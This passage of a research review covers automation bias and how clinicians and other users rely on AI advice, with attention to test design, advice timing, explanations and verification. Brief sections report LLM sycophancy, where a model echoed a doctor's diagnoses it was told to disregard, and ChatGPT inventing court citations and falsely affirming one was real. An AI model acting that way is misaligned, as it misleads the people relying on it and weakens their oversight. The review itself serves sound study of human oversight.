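Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so experiments like these may reveal nothing special about automation. Sánchez cites some supporting evidence, an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Comparing aided participants with an unaided group does not settle the question. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants with a biased AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of ten critical tissue samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The AI's advice clearly caused errors, but the same advice from a colleague might have caused just as many.

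This is a good reason not to accuse nurses of being unusually gullible towards machines. It matters less to a hospital deciding whether to buy a score, because the score would bring a new source of both right and wrong information onto the ward. If the score would replace a colleague's opinion, the hospital should compare the two. Otherwise the unaided nurse is the right comparison. *Human ai dyads need new evaluation models* reports that Rodman and Zwaan want evaluations to test whether people and AI together do better than people alone, so they seem to agree. A faulty score can also mislead every ward in the hospital on the same night, while a colleague misleads only the people she talks to.

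Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that a person who follows wrong advice has shown a bias only if she had enough information to work out that rejecting it was the better choice. Similarly, taking an umbrella because rain is likely is not a bad decision even if the day turns out dry. To work out whether to follow the advice, the person would need to know which outcomes are possible, how common they are, how the tool's output relates to them and how the researchers will score her answers. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly, but only 10 of the 39 had given participants this information in at least one condition.

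In the 2023 mammogram experiment, the tool's first ten suggestions were all correct. A radiologist who noticed this, and knew nothing else about the tool, could reasonably estimate its accuracy at about 92%. (The usual rule of thumb adds one success and one failure to the record, which gives 11/12.) If she expected to be right about 80% of the time herself, it made sense to defer when she was in doubt. The experimenters had in effect taught her to trust a tool that was then wrong 30% of the time. Vinas and colleagues likewise accept that the doctors in their study, who knew nothing else about the disease, may have had good reason to defer to what looked like an established system, but argue that the doctors' final ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries they had seen.

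Hullman's objection affects the choice of remedy more than the decision about introducing the tool, because a patient whose cancer goes undetected is no better off if the radiologist was being reasonable. If nurses follow bad advice because nobody has told them how often the score is wrong, the hospital can tell them, but if they know and follow it anyway, it will probably have to change the display or the way they work. To find out which is happening, the hospital should give nurses in the test the score's local accuracy, the base rate and some past cases with their outcomes, and tell them how it will mark their decisions. If it counts a missed collapse as ten times as bad as an unnecessary call, a nurse who thinks the two are equally bad will appear to make poor decisions when she is only pursuing a different goal.

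### Errors are rarer in service

In their mammogram experiment, Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in the main set wrong, and Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases for one group. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of a warning signal, also made three of six recommendations wrong. Sánchez points out that the error rate in the mammogram experiment is far higher than in systems in clinical use. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but the overall average from such a test is a poor guide to how well a ward would do with the tool.

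The solution is to keep the results for each kind of case separate, and then weight them by how often each kind occurs in practice. Suppose a hospital tests its nurses on equal numbers of three kinds of case and gets these results:

| The score's output | Nurses correct without the score | Nurses correct with it | Share of cases in the test | Share of cases on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly right | 76% | 90% | one third | 85% |
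| Borderline | 65% | 68% | one third | 10% |
| Clearly wrong | 80% | 40% | one third | 5% |

Across the whole test, the score lowers nurses' accuracy from 74% to 66%. With the ward's mix of cases, it raises their accuracy from 75% to 85%. Among 10,000 patients on the ward, nurses using the score would make 1,220 more correct decisions in the first two rows and 200 fewer in the third. The score is worth having unless each new mistake does more than six times as much harm as each mistake it prevents. This could happen if, for example, the new mistakes are missed collapses and most of the prevented ones are unnecessary calls.

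This calculation assumes that nurses would treat a wrong score on the ward as they do in the test, but they might well not. Dell'Acqua's recruiters stayed alert because their AI was visibly imperfect, so a test full of errors could make nurses more careful than they would be with a score that had been right for weeks. The 40% in the table would then be too optimistic. A hospital can reduce this problem by giving nurses a long run of mostly correct scores before the errors begin. Dratsch and colleagues did something similar with their first ten mammograms, though ten cases in one sitting can't closely reproduce a month of night shifts.

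### Rejecting good advice

If every score in a test were wrong, a nurse who ignored the scores would get full marks. The test therefore also needs patients for whom the score is right and nurses tend to be wrong. Nurses' answers in the unaided condition show which patients these are.

Under-reliance may explain why doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 76% in the trial where GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggest that the doctors may have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, and that they may also have written poor prompts. The trial did not test either explanation.

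The evidence from recruitment is more direct. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters with the better AI overrode it so often, and so badly, that accuracy fell from 85% to 74%. The calculation assumes that Dell'Acqua used a particular statistical method to produce the published figures. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. Yet Harvard D3 says the same recruiters delegated more to the AI than those with the worse one did. Both accounts can be right, because a recruiter who looks less carefully at each application may follow the tool more often and still override it in the wrong cases.

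Users can reject correct AI help and be misled by wrong help in the same session. In the trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, teams failed to use correct AI help in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by the AI in 1.7%. Highly skilled teams were particularly likely to keep a wrong answer when one of their AI teammates agreed with it. Teams could mute an AI teammate in the part of the game where it answered on its own. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, but one strong team muted its AI teammates too readily and missed their correct answers.

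For estimates, such as a percentage risk, researchers measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a nurse first estimates a patient's risk at 20%, the tool's score is 60% and she settles on 32%, the weight she gives the score is 12/40 = 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average weight of about 0.3, although 0.5 would generally be sensible for independent advice. The pathologists in their own study did better, giving the tool's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. But they were still reluctant to change their minds about which side of the 25% line a sample fell on, whether the tool was right or wrong.

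Half is the right weight only if the person and the tool are equally accurate. If their errors are independent and neither tends to err in one direction, the best weight is

(user's error)² / ((user's error)² + (tool's error)²)

where "error" is the typical size of a mistake. If the tool's typical error is half of the nurse's, the best weight is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A nurse who moves 30% of the way towards such a tool may feel that she is being open-minded, but she gets only about half of the improvement it could give her.

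A hospital that worries only about over-reliance could make this worse, because repeated warnings about the score's mistakes might raise B while lowering A. In the original 100 cases, only the score was right in 20 and only the nurse was right in 10. Raising B from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore gain two correct decisions, but lowering A from 0.6 to 0.4 would lose four.

### Results that should stop an introduction

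Before it sees any results, the hospital should write down what would stop it from introducing the tool, as the MASAI researchers did for their breast screening trial. Once the results are in, people who have spent a year on the project will find reasons to go ahead. Morey and colleagues say that every tool they tested had performed impressively by itself, and that this put organisations under considerable pressure to use it.

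If the test results, weighted to match the hospital's wards, show that nurses do no better with the score than without it, the hospital should not introduce the score to improve decisions. It might still introduce the score if doing so saves a lot of work and the test was large enough to rule out a meaningful loss of accuracy.

A hospital should not use a score that makes nurses much worse at spotting patients who could die, even if it improves their decisions on average. In the table above, nurses fell from 80% to 40% correct when the score was clearly wrong. If most of the patients with clearly wrong scores were taking a drug that slows the heart, for example, the hospital could exclude patients on that drug and test again. If the hospital can't identify such patients in advance, and most of the 200 extra mistakes would be missed collapses, it should stop using the score.

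If the test includes too few wrong recommendations, the hospital has reason to wait, since an interval for B from 0.19 to 0.81 is too wide to justify either adopting or rejecting the score. If only newly qualified nurses do worse with the score, the hospital could limit its use to other nurses, but it should first check the difference on new cases. AI Frontiers reports that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will benefit from a tool or recover from its mistakes.

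Sometimes the nurses will do better with the score than without it, but worse than the score alone. According to Medical Economics, a 2026 essay in JAMA predicts this wherever AI alone consistently outperforms people alone. Unaided nurses still do worst in this case, so the result is no reason to stop using the score. The hospital should consider letting a high score trigger the call by itself, or look for ways to get nurses to reject less of its good advice.

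When a test reveals a dangerous error, the supplier will probably offer to fix it. Morey and colleagues warn against relying on such fixes and would rather focus on helping users recognise and recover from failures nobody predicted. They argue that no test finds every weakness and that a fix can introduce new ones. The hospital should therefore repeat the joint test after a major fix, using patients the supplier has not seen. This is slow and expensive, so a small hospital may have to share the work with others considering the same tool.

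## Choosing who judges first and what the user sees

If a test shows that nurses accept too much of a score's bad advice or reject too much of its good advice, the hospital can change how it presents the score without changing the score itself. For example, it can change when nurses see the advice.

| When the advice appears | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the nurse judges | It is quick, and she can build on it | She may anchor on it, and nobody learns what she would have decided alone |
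| After she has given an answer | Her judgement is independent, and the hospital can measure it | It takes longer, and she may defend her first answer |
| When she asks for it | It doesn't interrupt her when she is sure | She won't ask when she is sure and wrong |
| When she and the tool disagree | It interrupts her least | She will read silence as agreement |

If the screen showed advice only when the nurse and the score disagreed, it would interrupt her for 30 patients in the earlier example instead of all 100. But she would first have to enter an opinion on all 100, and seeing no advice would reassure her about the five patients whom both she and the score get wrong, much as an AI teammate's agreement did in the trivia tournaments.

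The other choice is what the advice consists of. A bare answer ("call the doctor") is quick to read but gives the nurse no way to judge it, so designers often add a confidence figure or an explanation. They can also leave out the answer and show only evidence, such as a chart of falling blood pressure. *Who Does What* discusses a similar approach, in which an LLM asks guiding questions. Leaving out the answer protects the nurse's independence. However, the score is right and the nurse wrong about 20 of the 100 patients, and the nurse will still misjudge some of them if the score's answer is hidden. Showing only evidence therefore makes most sense when the tool is weaker than its user.

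### AI first or doctor first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compares the first two timings most directly. Seventy US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones used in the earlier trial where access to GPT-4 barely helped. This time GPT-4 had detailed instructions to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and set out the evidence for and against each one. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, and could then revise their answers after seeing the AI's.

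Doctors scored 85% when the AI judged first and 82% when it judged second, compared with 75% when they used only ordinary references. The AI alone scored about as well as either group or slightly better (the paper gives 87% in one place and 90% in another), so the trial found that the AI improved doctors' scores but not that doctors with the AI outperformed the AI alone.

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points against it. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point gap. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This group was also slightly faster, at 631 seconds per case against 688, but that difference was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded six doctors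 who had not followed the instructions.

The AI's advice also made some answers worse. Doctors answered first in 146 cases. After they saw the AI's analysis, their score for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of those cases (8%) and rose in 52. The other doctors had no earlier answer to compare, so the AI may have misled them just as often, or more often, and no one could have known. A hospital that wants to know whether its tool is misleading staff therefore has a strong reason to have them answer first at least some of the time.

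The size of the benefit is uncertain. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of these doctors' seven-point gain may have come from thinking again. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to their design, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. That is plausible, but the doctors in this trial were also more likely to have used generative AI before. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

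Advice can also run alongside the user's own thinking. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors question simulated patients by voice while an assistant listened and kept updating its suggestions on the screen. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer. (The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations, and the unassisted doctors could not look anything up.)

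The researchers also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations without showing doctors its output, which more experiments should do. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't. Doctors made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion because hard cases mislead both people and software. Only the 17-percentage-point difference could be due to over-reliance, and it was not statistically significant.

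### When the AI copies the doctor

A second opinion is useful because it can differ from the first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors who answered first pasted the case and their own answers into the AI system together. The system had instructions to finish its own analysis before considering theirs. The researchers later checked, in 29 encounters from each group, how often the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses.

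The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the encounters where it had received the doctor's answers. Where it had received only the case, its list contained all three diagnoses of a comparable doctor from the other group in 3%. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Two competent readers of the same case will naturally overlap somewhat, but the case alone can't explain a rise from 1 encounter in 29 to 14 in 29.

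An LLM generates its answer from all the text it receives, and telling it to disregard part of that text does not remove that part. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which developers can reinforce by training a model on answers that people rate highly. The doctor reads her own idea in different words and takes it as confirmation. The AI is also less likely to suggest what she missed.

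The check came after the trial and covered only two of the six cases, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the precaution is easy to implement. The software can send the LLM the case without the doctor's answer, store the LLM's answer, and show it only after the doctor has committed to her own.

A deterioration score calculated from vital signs can't reproduce the nurse's opinion in this way, because her opinion isn't an input. CONCERN is calculated from nurses' charting and reproduces their opinions by design, so a nurse should not treat its red icon as a second opinion.

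### Making users think first

Asking for an answer before showing advice is one form of cognitive forcing, the practice of designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a recommendation. In the standard experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

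| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people avoided, though they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the figures imply that people's accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to about 67%. In the earlier formula, forcing raised B and lowered A. It would help on a ward where accepting a wrong score does much more harm than rejecting a right one, but otherwise it might achieve nothing.

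Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased advice on psychiatric judgements of who might become violent. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the people a hospital would most want to reach. *Who Does What* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

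Forcing also takes time and reduces users' goodwill. A 30-second wait for each of twelve patients adds six minutes to a nurse's round. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduce over-reliance most are often those people find frustrating or cumbersome. A nurse who has to type an opinion before seeing every score may soon type anything that makes the box go away, and her entries will then no longer reflect her judgement.

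People who commit to an answer can also become attached to it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), students solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When it contradicted theirs, they switched 82% of the time if they had been least confident and 36% of the time if most confident. Sticking with a confident answer is sensible if confident people are usually right, but it also means they keep the answers they were confident about and got wrong.

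Earlier studies disagree about whether advice should come before or after the user's own answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite one in which people decided better when advice came after, while the paper on the radiology experiment described below cites research in which early suggestions helped doctors and late ones barely did. Together with the Everett trial, these findings give no good reason to make every user answer first every time. A hospital could require users to answer first only for slow, serious decisions and for a random sample of routine ones, which would be enough to measure A and B.

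### Overall accuracy, confidence and past record

Suppliers usually state how accurate a tool is overall. A nurse can use that figure to decide whether to follow the tool in general, but not which of its recommendations to doubt. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared overall accuracy with two figures that change from case to case. They asked 272 people to judge from details such as age, education and working hours whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI judged 80% of them correctly.

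| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Both also scored slightly above the AI's own 80%, which is rare in this field, although the researchers did not test that difference.

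Showing participants the AI's overall accuracy along with its answer, rather than the answer alone, raised the odds that they followed the AI by about a third, whether it was right or wrong, though the increase for wrong answers was not statistically significant. It did not make them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The two case-by-case figures roughly doubled the odds of following correct advice and left the odds of following wrong advice about the same.

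That last average combines two opposite effects. The researchers chose the AI's errors so that half came with a suitably low confidence figure and half with a misleadingly high one. The odds that participants followed an error fell by about 40% when the figure was low and nearly tripled when it was high. The record on similar people showed the same pattern, with a fall of 45% and a near doubling. A case-by-case figure therefore helps users catch the errors it flags but makes them more likely to follow the others.

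*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later paper from the same group, recommends showing doctors the AI's record on similar cases and says this is especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original data don't support that claim. People who saw the record followed such errors more often than people who saw only the answer, and the two case-by-case displays did not differ significantly. The study could hardly have shown an advantage for the record, because the researchers chose cases in which the AI's record was good whenever its confidence was high. The best argument for showing the record, that it might expose misplaced confidence, remains untested.

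Telling nurses how often a score has been right for similar patients is still worth testing on a ward. A hospital that has run a score without showing it to staff could tell a nurse, for example, that the score was right about 62 of the last 100 patients taking a drug that slows the heart. But groups of similar patients soon become small. If the score was right about 16 of 20 such patients, its true accuracy for the group could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

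Confidence figures are easier to supply and may save time. In *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020), people who saw calibrated confidence figures while checking facts were right 91.8% of the time instead of 89.8%, and took 32 seconds per judgement instead of 37. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) also found a small gain over showing the prediction alone.

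These gains depend on calibration. Another study by Cohen and colleagues used logic questions from the US law school admission test, on which the LLM often reported very high probabilities for wrong answers. Participants who saw the probabilities got 47.0% of the questions right, no better than the 48.5% for those who saw only the LLM's answer.

### Why explanations help in one study and fail in another

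Explanations did little to protect users from a faulty tool in a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, though many people expect them to. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged the likely causes of patients' breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that they were right 73% of the time unaided. A normal AI model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with image-based explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

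A newer experiment looks much more favourable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms.

| Form of advice | Change in accuracy against no AI | Accuracy of GPT-4's diagnosis | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
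|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 points | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that doctors could check the reasoning and override it when it was flawed, but that a list of five possible diagnoses made them stop considering any others.

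The figures support the second half of that argument better than the first. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The group that saw the reasoning did better partly because they accepted correct diagnoses more often (91 to 94% of the time, against 81 to 90%), and partly because GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step. Its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 80%, which left only four wrong cases, so the 30% is a rough estimate.

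When the researchers kept only cases that GPT-4 got right in all three forms or wrong in all three, the advantage of reasoning disappeared. They point out that this also removes the cases where the advice made the most difference. Reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted statistically for GPT-4's accuracy.

The two experiments agree more than their main results suggest. Jabbour's team tested whether explanations protect people from a bad model's errors, and found that they didn't. Spitzer and colleagues measured average accuracy with a model that was usually right, and with such a model a persuasive explanation moves most people towards the correct answer. Neither experiment found that users were much better at rejecting wrong advice when it came with an explanation than when they saw only the answer.

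The form of the explanation also matters. Highlighting part of an X-ray can show a doctor where the software found its evidence, but not whether the conclusion follows. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues argue in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) that such techniques give physicians no way to verify a prediction. Written reasoning at least contains claims that a doctor can check against the scan, although it may not reflect how the LLM reached its answer.

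Explanations can help people catch errors when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The results from Cohen and colleagues fit this pattern. On visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation raised their confidence but left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%. On the verbal logic questions, where a reader can follow the argument line by line, an LLM's explanation raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Participants also corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer.

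The two tasks used different AI models and different kinds of explanation, so ease of checking may not be the whole reason. Explanations can also affect users differently. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, some explanations reduced over-reliance among people who dislike effortful thinking but increased over-reliance among people who enjoy it.

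On the ward, a good explanation would be "breathing rate up from 16 to 26 in two hours", which the nurse can confirm by counting breaths. A paragraph of fluent reasoning about the patient's likely course would take her longer to check than to read, and might make her more confident in the score whether or not it is right. Combining explanations with feedback on outcomes may work better, but that is a matter of training.

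### Giving the user part of the task

Another approach is to ask the person for part of the answer instead of asking them to judge the whole answer. Xu and colleagues tried this on the same low-confidence questions for which people had been shown the LLM's two most likely answers. Seeing two answers had helped significantly only when the LLM was right, and people had tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

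This time the LLM split each question into about nine parts, sent the parts where its confidence was low (on average a fifth of them) to a person, and then combined all the answers into one. This method did not show the same lopsided pattern. Xu and colleagues think this is because people answered the parts without seeing the model's answers, but they describe the method as showing the model's proposed answers on the screen.

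Results varied greatly with the task. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a search. It fell by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and did not improve on detecting deception. Each figure comes from at most 30 questions, so only the broad pattern deserves much weight.

The approach failed on deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding something, the LLM produced subtasks about gardening, and no one was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

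A hospital could use the same idea by giving the nurse a form that covers what the software can't measure, such as whether the patient is newly confused or has turned grey, and including her answers in the score. She would contribute what she knows without first seeing a number that might sway her. But the designers would decide in advance which observations count, so the form should also ask whether anything else about the patient worries her.

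## Checking the tool's recommendations

A proper check of a recommendation uses evidence that doesn't depend on the tool's answer. Rereading the tool's explanation can reveal bad reasoning, but it can't show that the facts behind the reasoning are wrong. For example, a nurse who doubts a deterioration score might open its explanation and see a pulse of 160. If the sensor has slipped and the patient's real pulse is 80, the explanation repeats the mistake, because the software calculated the score from the same reading. The nurse could find the mistake by taking the pulse at the wrist for 30 seconds.

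Checks vary in how independent they are of the tool. A nurse who compares the tool's score with the chart may find that the software misread an entry, but she won't find an entry that was wrong to begin with.

### Setting up a check

Staff who are told only to "verify the output" must work out what to check, and what to check it against, when they are busiest. It is better to decide this in advance.

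| What to settle | On a ward | In a law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs need a check | High scores, and low scores for patients who worry the nurse | Every court decision that an LLM cites |
| What to check against | The patient: pulse taken by hand, breaths counted | A legal database and the text of the decision |
| Time allowed | Three minutes | One minute to find the decision, longer to read it |
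| What to record | What the nurse measured, and whether it matched | Who read the decision, and when |
| Who resolves a disagreement | The doctor on call | The partner who signs the filing |

Naming the source is probably the most important of these, because people otherwise check whatever is easiest to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The participants tested the agents' work and looked through the results, but did not gather the evidence they needed to discover a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they were much better at finding the defects in some tasks than in others.

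A better display may not lead to better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new design that set out an agent's assumptions. The design helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. The record of a check should therefore state what the person compared and against what, because a ticked box or a confidence rating is little indication of whether the check could have found an error.

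### Fabricated legal citations

In 2023, lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it had answered yes. Searching a legal database would have taken about a minute. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The publicity did not stop others from doing the same. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases of fabricated material in court filings. Some judges have concluded that fines are too weak a penalty. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar. One had taken the citations from ChatGPT, and the other two had put their names to the filings without checking them.

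If a cited decision can't be found, that is practically conclusive evidence of an error, like the obvious errors that Peng and colleagues would let one side override. But finding the decision shows only that it exists. Someone still has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument, which can take half an hour.

### Why people skip checks

The lawyers had not been given a database to check, but the 120 medical students in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) prescribed medicines on a simulated system with a reliable drug reference built in. The researchers told them that the system's alerts could be wrong, and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

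One medicine in each scenario was dangerous for the patient. When the system failed to flag it and flagged a harmless one instead, fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine than when there were no alerts. Looking it up often didn't prevent the error. 46% of students with wrong alerts and 35% of those without alerts prescribed the dangerous medicine despite having opened the right page. Students who avoided errors spent more of their time reading, which is one reason to set aside time for checks as well as require them.

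One explanation is that people check when the benefit seems worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in the five studies with 731 participants mentioned earlier. People had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. They could solve the maze themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked.

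Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. On the largest mazes, which took a long time to solve, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance, but on small and medium mazes it made no clear difference. Writing the same route out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't help either, because following the list was tedious. In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

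This suggests making checks easier before urging people to be careful. It may also explain why the lawyers didn't check their citations. Checking would have taken almost no effort, but a brief full of plausible citations gives a lawyer little reason to expect a mistake.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reached a compatible conclusion from 40 studies, six of them in health care. They found automation bias even when people were doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify, although many researchers had believed it arises only when people are doing several things at once. Few of the studies had tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the evidence for this pattern is patchy.

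The prescribing experiment doesn't fit the pattern very well. Students were as likely to open the relevant page when prescribing eight medicines as when prescribing three, although they spent a smaller share of their time reading. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier report on the experiment, found that complexity had no effect on errors caused by wrong alerts. Students who missed dangerous medicines also experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them. Some people probably skip a check because they don't realize they need one, and making the check easier won't help them much.

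### Explanations that let people check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the tool's answer. For example, a user can verify a proposed route through a maze by following it, even though finding the route is hard. A list of the factors that most influenced a prediction doesn't allow this kind of check, because the user can agree that all of them matter and still not know whether the prediction is right.

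Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In 24, it did not. People and AI together outperformed either alone in only three of those, and in all three they also did so without the explanation. In the other five, the explanation allowed verification, and people and AI together outperformed either alone every time. The difference is large, but five is a small number, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

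Some checks can also show that the AI's reasoning is wrong without showing that its recommendation is wrong. If the AI's route crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the exit it leads to may still be right. Similarly, a nurse who finds that a sensor has slipped knows she can't rely on the score, but she still has to examine the patient to find out whether he is well.

An AI's fact-check is harder to verify than a citation, because someone has to read the evidence and judge it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Two documents the AI had used were available on the same screen. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

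Nearly two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that gave links to outside sources, 10 to 28% of people clicked on them. Putting the source beside the answer seems to encourage checking, although these participants had little else to do and the choice they faced gave them a clear reason to check.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment shows that people still accept many wrong answers when they have the documents to check, but not how much the documents helped, because everyone had access to them.

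Written explanations reduced checking. Of the people who saw only a verdict and a certainty figure, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those who also saw an explanation. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts, so the explanations may have saved some reading without doing harm. However, people who trusted the AI more, whom checks are meant to protect, tended to use the documents less.

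The AI had been given the same documents. Reading them can show that the AI drew the wrong conclusion, but if the documents are misleading, the reader will be misled too. Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A professional fact-checker would have to look for other sources, which takes far more work than looking up a court decision.

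### Rare errors are easier to miss

People find it harder to keep checking a tool as it improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to find a perfect T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated detector that drew a box around its choice and whose accuracy varied from 50 to 95%. Even a poor detector helped when it was right, but people noticed fewer of the errors made by a very accurate one.

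People were also much worse at catching a missed T than a box around the wrong shape. A wrong box showed them where to look, but to catch a missed T they had to search the whole picture. A deterioration score has the same weakness. A false high score brings the nurse to the bedside, where she can see that the patient is fine, but a false low score gives her no reason to go.

Using a less accurate tool is not a solution. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Instructions helped somewhat in an experiment by Matzen and colleagues, where people who were told that images without a T mattered most caught more of the detector's misses. A hospital could tell nurses to concentrate on low scores, but a short online experiment is weak evidence that this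 would work over months of night shifts.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, concludes that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias, and that people become less complacent when they put more effort into verification. The second finding is encouraging if a hospital can get people to make that effort, but the earlier report on the prescribing experiment found that such attempts had had little success.

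### What checking costs

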